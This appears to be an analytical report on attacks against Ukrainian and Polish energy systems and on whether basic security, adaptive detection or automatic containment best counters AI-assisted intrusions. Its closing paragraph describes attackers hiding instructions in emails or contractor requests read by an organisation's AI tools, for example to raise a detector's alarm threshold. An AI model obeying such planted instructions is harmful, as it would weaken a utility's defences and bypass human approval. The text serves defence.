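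These accounts are based on the judgement of officials and experts, and they do not measure how much faster the attacks have become. AI-written code can also be poor. The wiper used against the Polish manufacturing company in 2025 contained a function that a language model had probably written. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was much slower than overwriting the whole file. AI models have improved considerably since then.

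### Would basic security have been enough?

Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, argues that basic measures, such as multi-factor authentication (requiring a second login step), would still prevent attacks that use AI. He told Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, that the FBI keeps finding the same precautions neglected when it investigates, and that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months.

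The table shows how far five of the attacks support this view.

| Attack | Weakness the attackers used | Known time inside before the disruption | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen passwords, apparently no second login step | Possibly six months or more | Power cuts lasting several hours |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Unknown | More than three months | Power cut |
| Polish wind and solar farms | No second login step, default passwords | At least three weeks at some sites | Loss of remote control, but not of generation |
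| Large Polish plant | No second login step | Seven to nine months, if one group was responsible | None reported |
| Smaller Polish plant | Poorly separated mobile network, default password | 11 days | Turbine and water treatment stopped |

In four of the five cases, a second login step or a new password would have closed a route that the attackers used. The workstations that survived at the Polish farms show that a changed password can be enough to stop an attacker in a hurry. After the Polish attack, CISA and the US Department of Energy urged operators to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to do so in future, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

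A determined group may find another route, though. At the smaller plant, the intruders twice failed to log in to the firewall, but they had already entered through the mobile network. Some devices at the wind and solar farms could check that new software was genuine, but nobody had switched the check on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it.

Patching is also harder in a control network than in an office, because a utility cannot restart a substation controller whenever an update appears. Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, told the conference covered by Starks that organisations now need to install security updates continuously instead of once a quarter, starting with the greatest risks. Segmentation, which divides a network so that devices can contact only those they need, can protect equipment that has to wait for updates. It would also have blocked the route through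 a mobile network into the smaller Polish plant. CERT Polska recommends treating such networks as untrusted and permitting only the connections that a site requires.

Proctor told Greig that most users of exposed controllers do not know about the exposure, because an outside supplier introduced it. John Gallagher, an executive at an automated security company, told Sabin that basic guidance alone will not keep pace with attackers, because defenders depend on slow budgets and legislation. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His argument is also about how slowly organisations adopt basic measures, which is not evidence that the measures fail once in place.

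If a utility still has default passwords or allows remote access without a second login step, fixing those weaknesses is a much better use of money than making a detector harder to evade. A robust detector of false readings would not have prevented any of the attacks in the table.

### Do automated attacks make adaptive detection necessary?

Basic measures are less effective against intruders who already have valid passwords and use the system's own tools, as in Ukraine in October 2022, so a utility then needs some way to detect them. In every case in the table, the intruders were inside for at least 11 days before the disruption, so even a detector that took a day to raise an alarm could have given a useful warning.

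Detecting the intruders would not necessarily have required machine learning. They scanned the smaller Polish plant's network on a Sunday, eight days before the attack. Checking traffic against a simple list of which devices may contact which others could have revealed the scan. CERT Polska recommends segmenting the network and monitoring traffic for departures from the expected pattern. NSA and its partner agencies also recommend alarms for abnormal traffic. Netresec, which sells monitoring software, notes in *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* that its founder had publicly given almost the same two pieces of advice more than 15 years earlier.

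Automation makes attacks faster, but not necessarily harder to detect. The FBI lists sudden bursts of network traffic among the possible signs of an AI-run attack, and these could make it easier to detect than a patient human intruder. However, defenders would have less time to react. If an AI agent reduced the 11 days at the smaller plant to a few hours, a team that checked its alerts every morning could see them too late. The speed of automated attacks is therefore a stronger reason to respond faster than to build detectors that resist evasion.

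The case for those detectors depends on attackers learning what the monitors look for. The US agencies suggest looking for controller traffic outside working hours and connection patterns that seem automated. Attackers could evade both checks by running their scripts during working hours and varying the timing. The early intruder at the large Polish plant already worked mostly in business hours, and the scripts described in August were disguised as monitoring tools. AI would make such adjustments easier to try.

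Attackers will have more reason to adapt as utilities close the easy routes and install more monitoring. A utility that has done the basics should therefore test its detectors against attackers who adapt, even though no report on these incidents describes an attacker defeating a learned detector. Utilities that face patient, state-backed groups have the strongest reason to run such tests.

### Automatic containment

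The FBI advises organisations to make basic containment automatic, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected systems. Security staff can then review what happened and decide what else to do. The security software at the large Polish plant worked in much this way when it blocked the wiper. Waiting for approval on each of more than 100 computers would have given the wiper time to destroy data.

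The advice needs more care in a control network, where the "affected system" may be the server through which operators see the grid. Disconnecting less central equipment may be less risky, since the Polish farms kept generating after grid operators lost contact with them. A utility could test in advance which sites run safely without a remote connection, and let software disconnect them automatically. It should still require approval for more disruptive steps, such as isolating the main control server or stopping a turbine.

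Resetting a damaged controller also calls for human judgement. At the smaller Polish plant, resetting shortened the outage but destroyed evidence. A person can decide whether there is time to copy the logs before a reset.

The FBI also calls for human approval of some actions by an organisation's own AI tools when they read material from outside, such as emails, invoices or customer requests. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, so these tools should not be able to make payments, change records or alter system settings unless a person confirms the action. At a utility, this would mean that an AI assistant that reads contractors' maintenance requests should not be able to raise a detector's alarm threshold without a person's approval.
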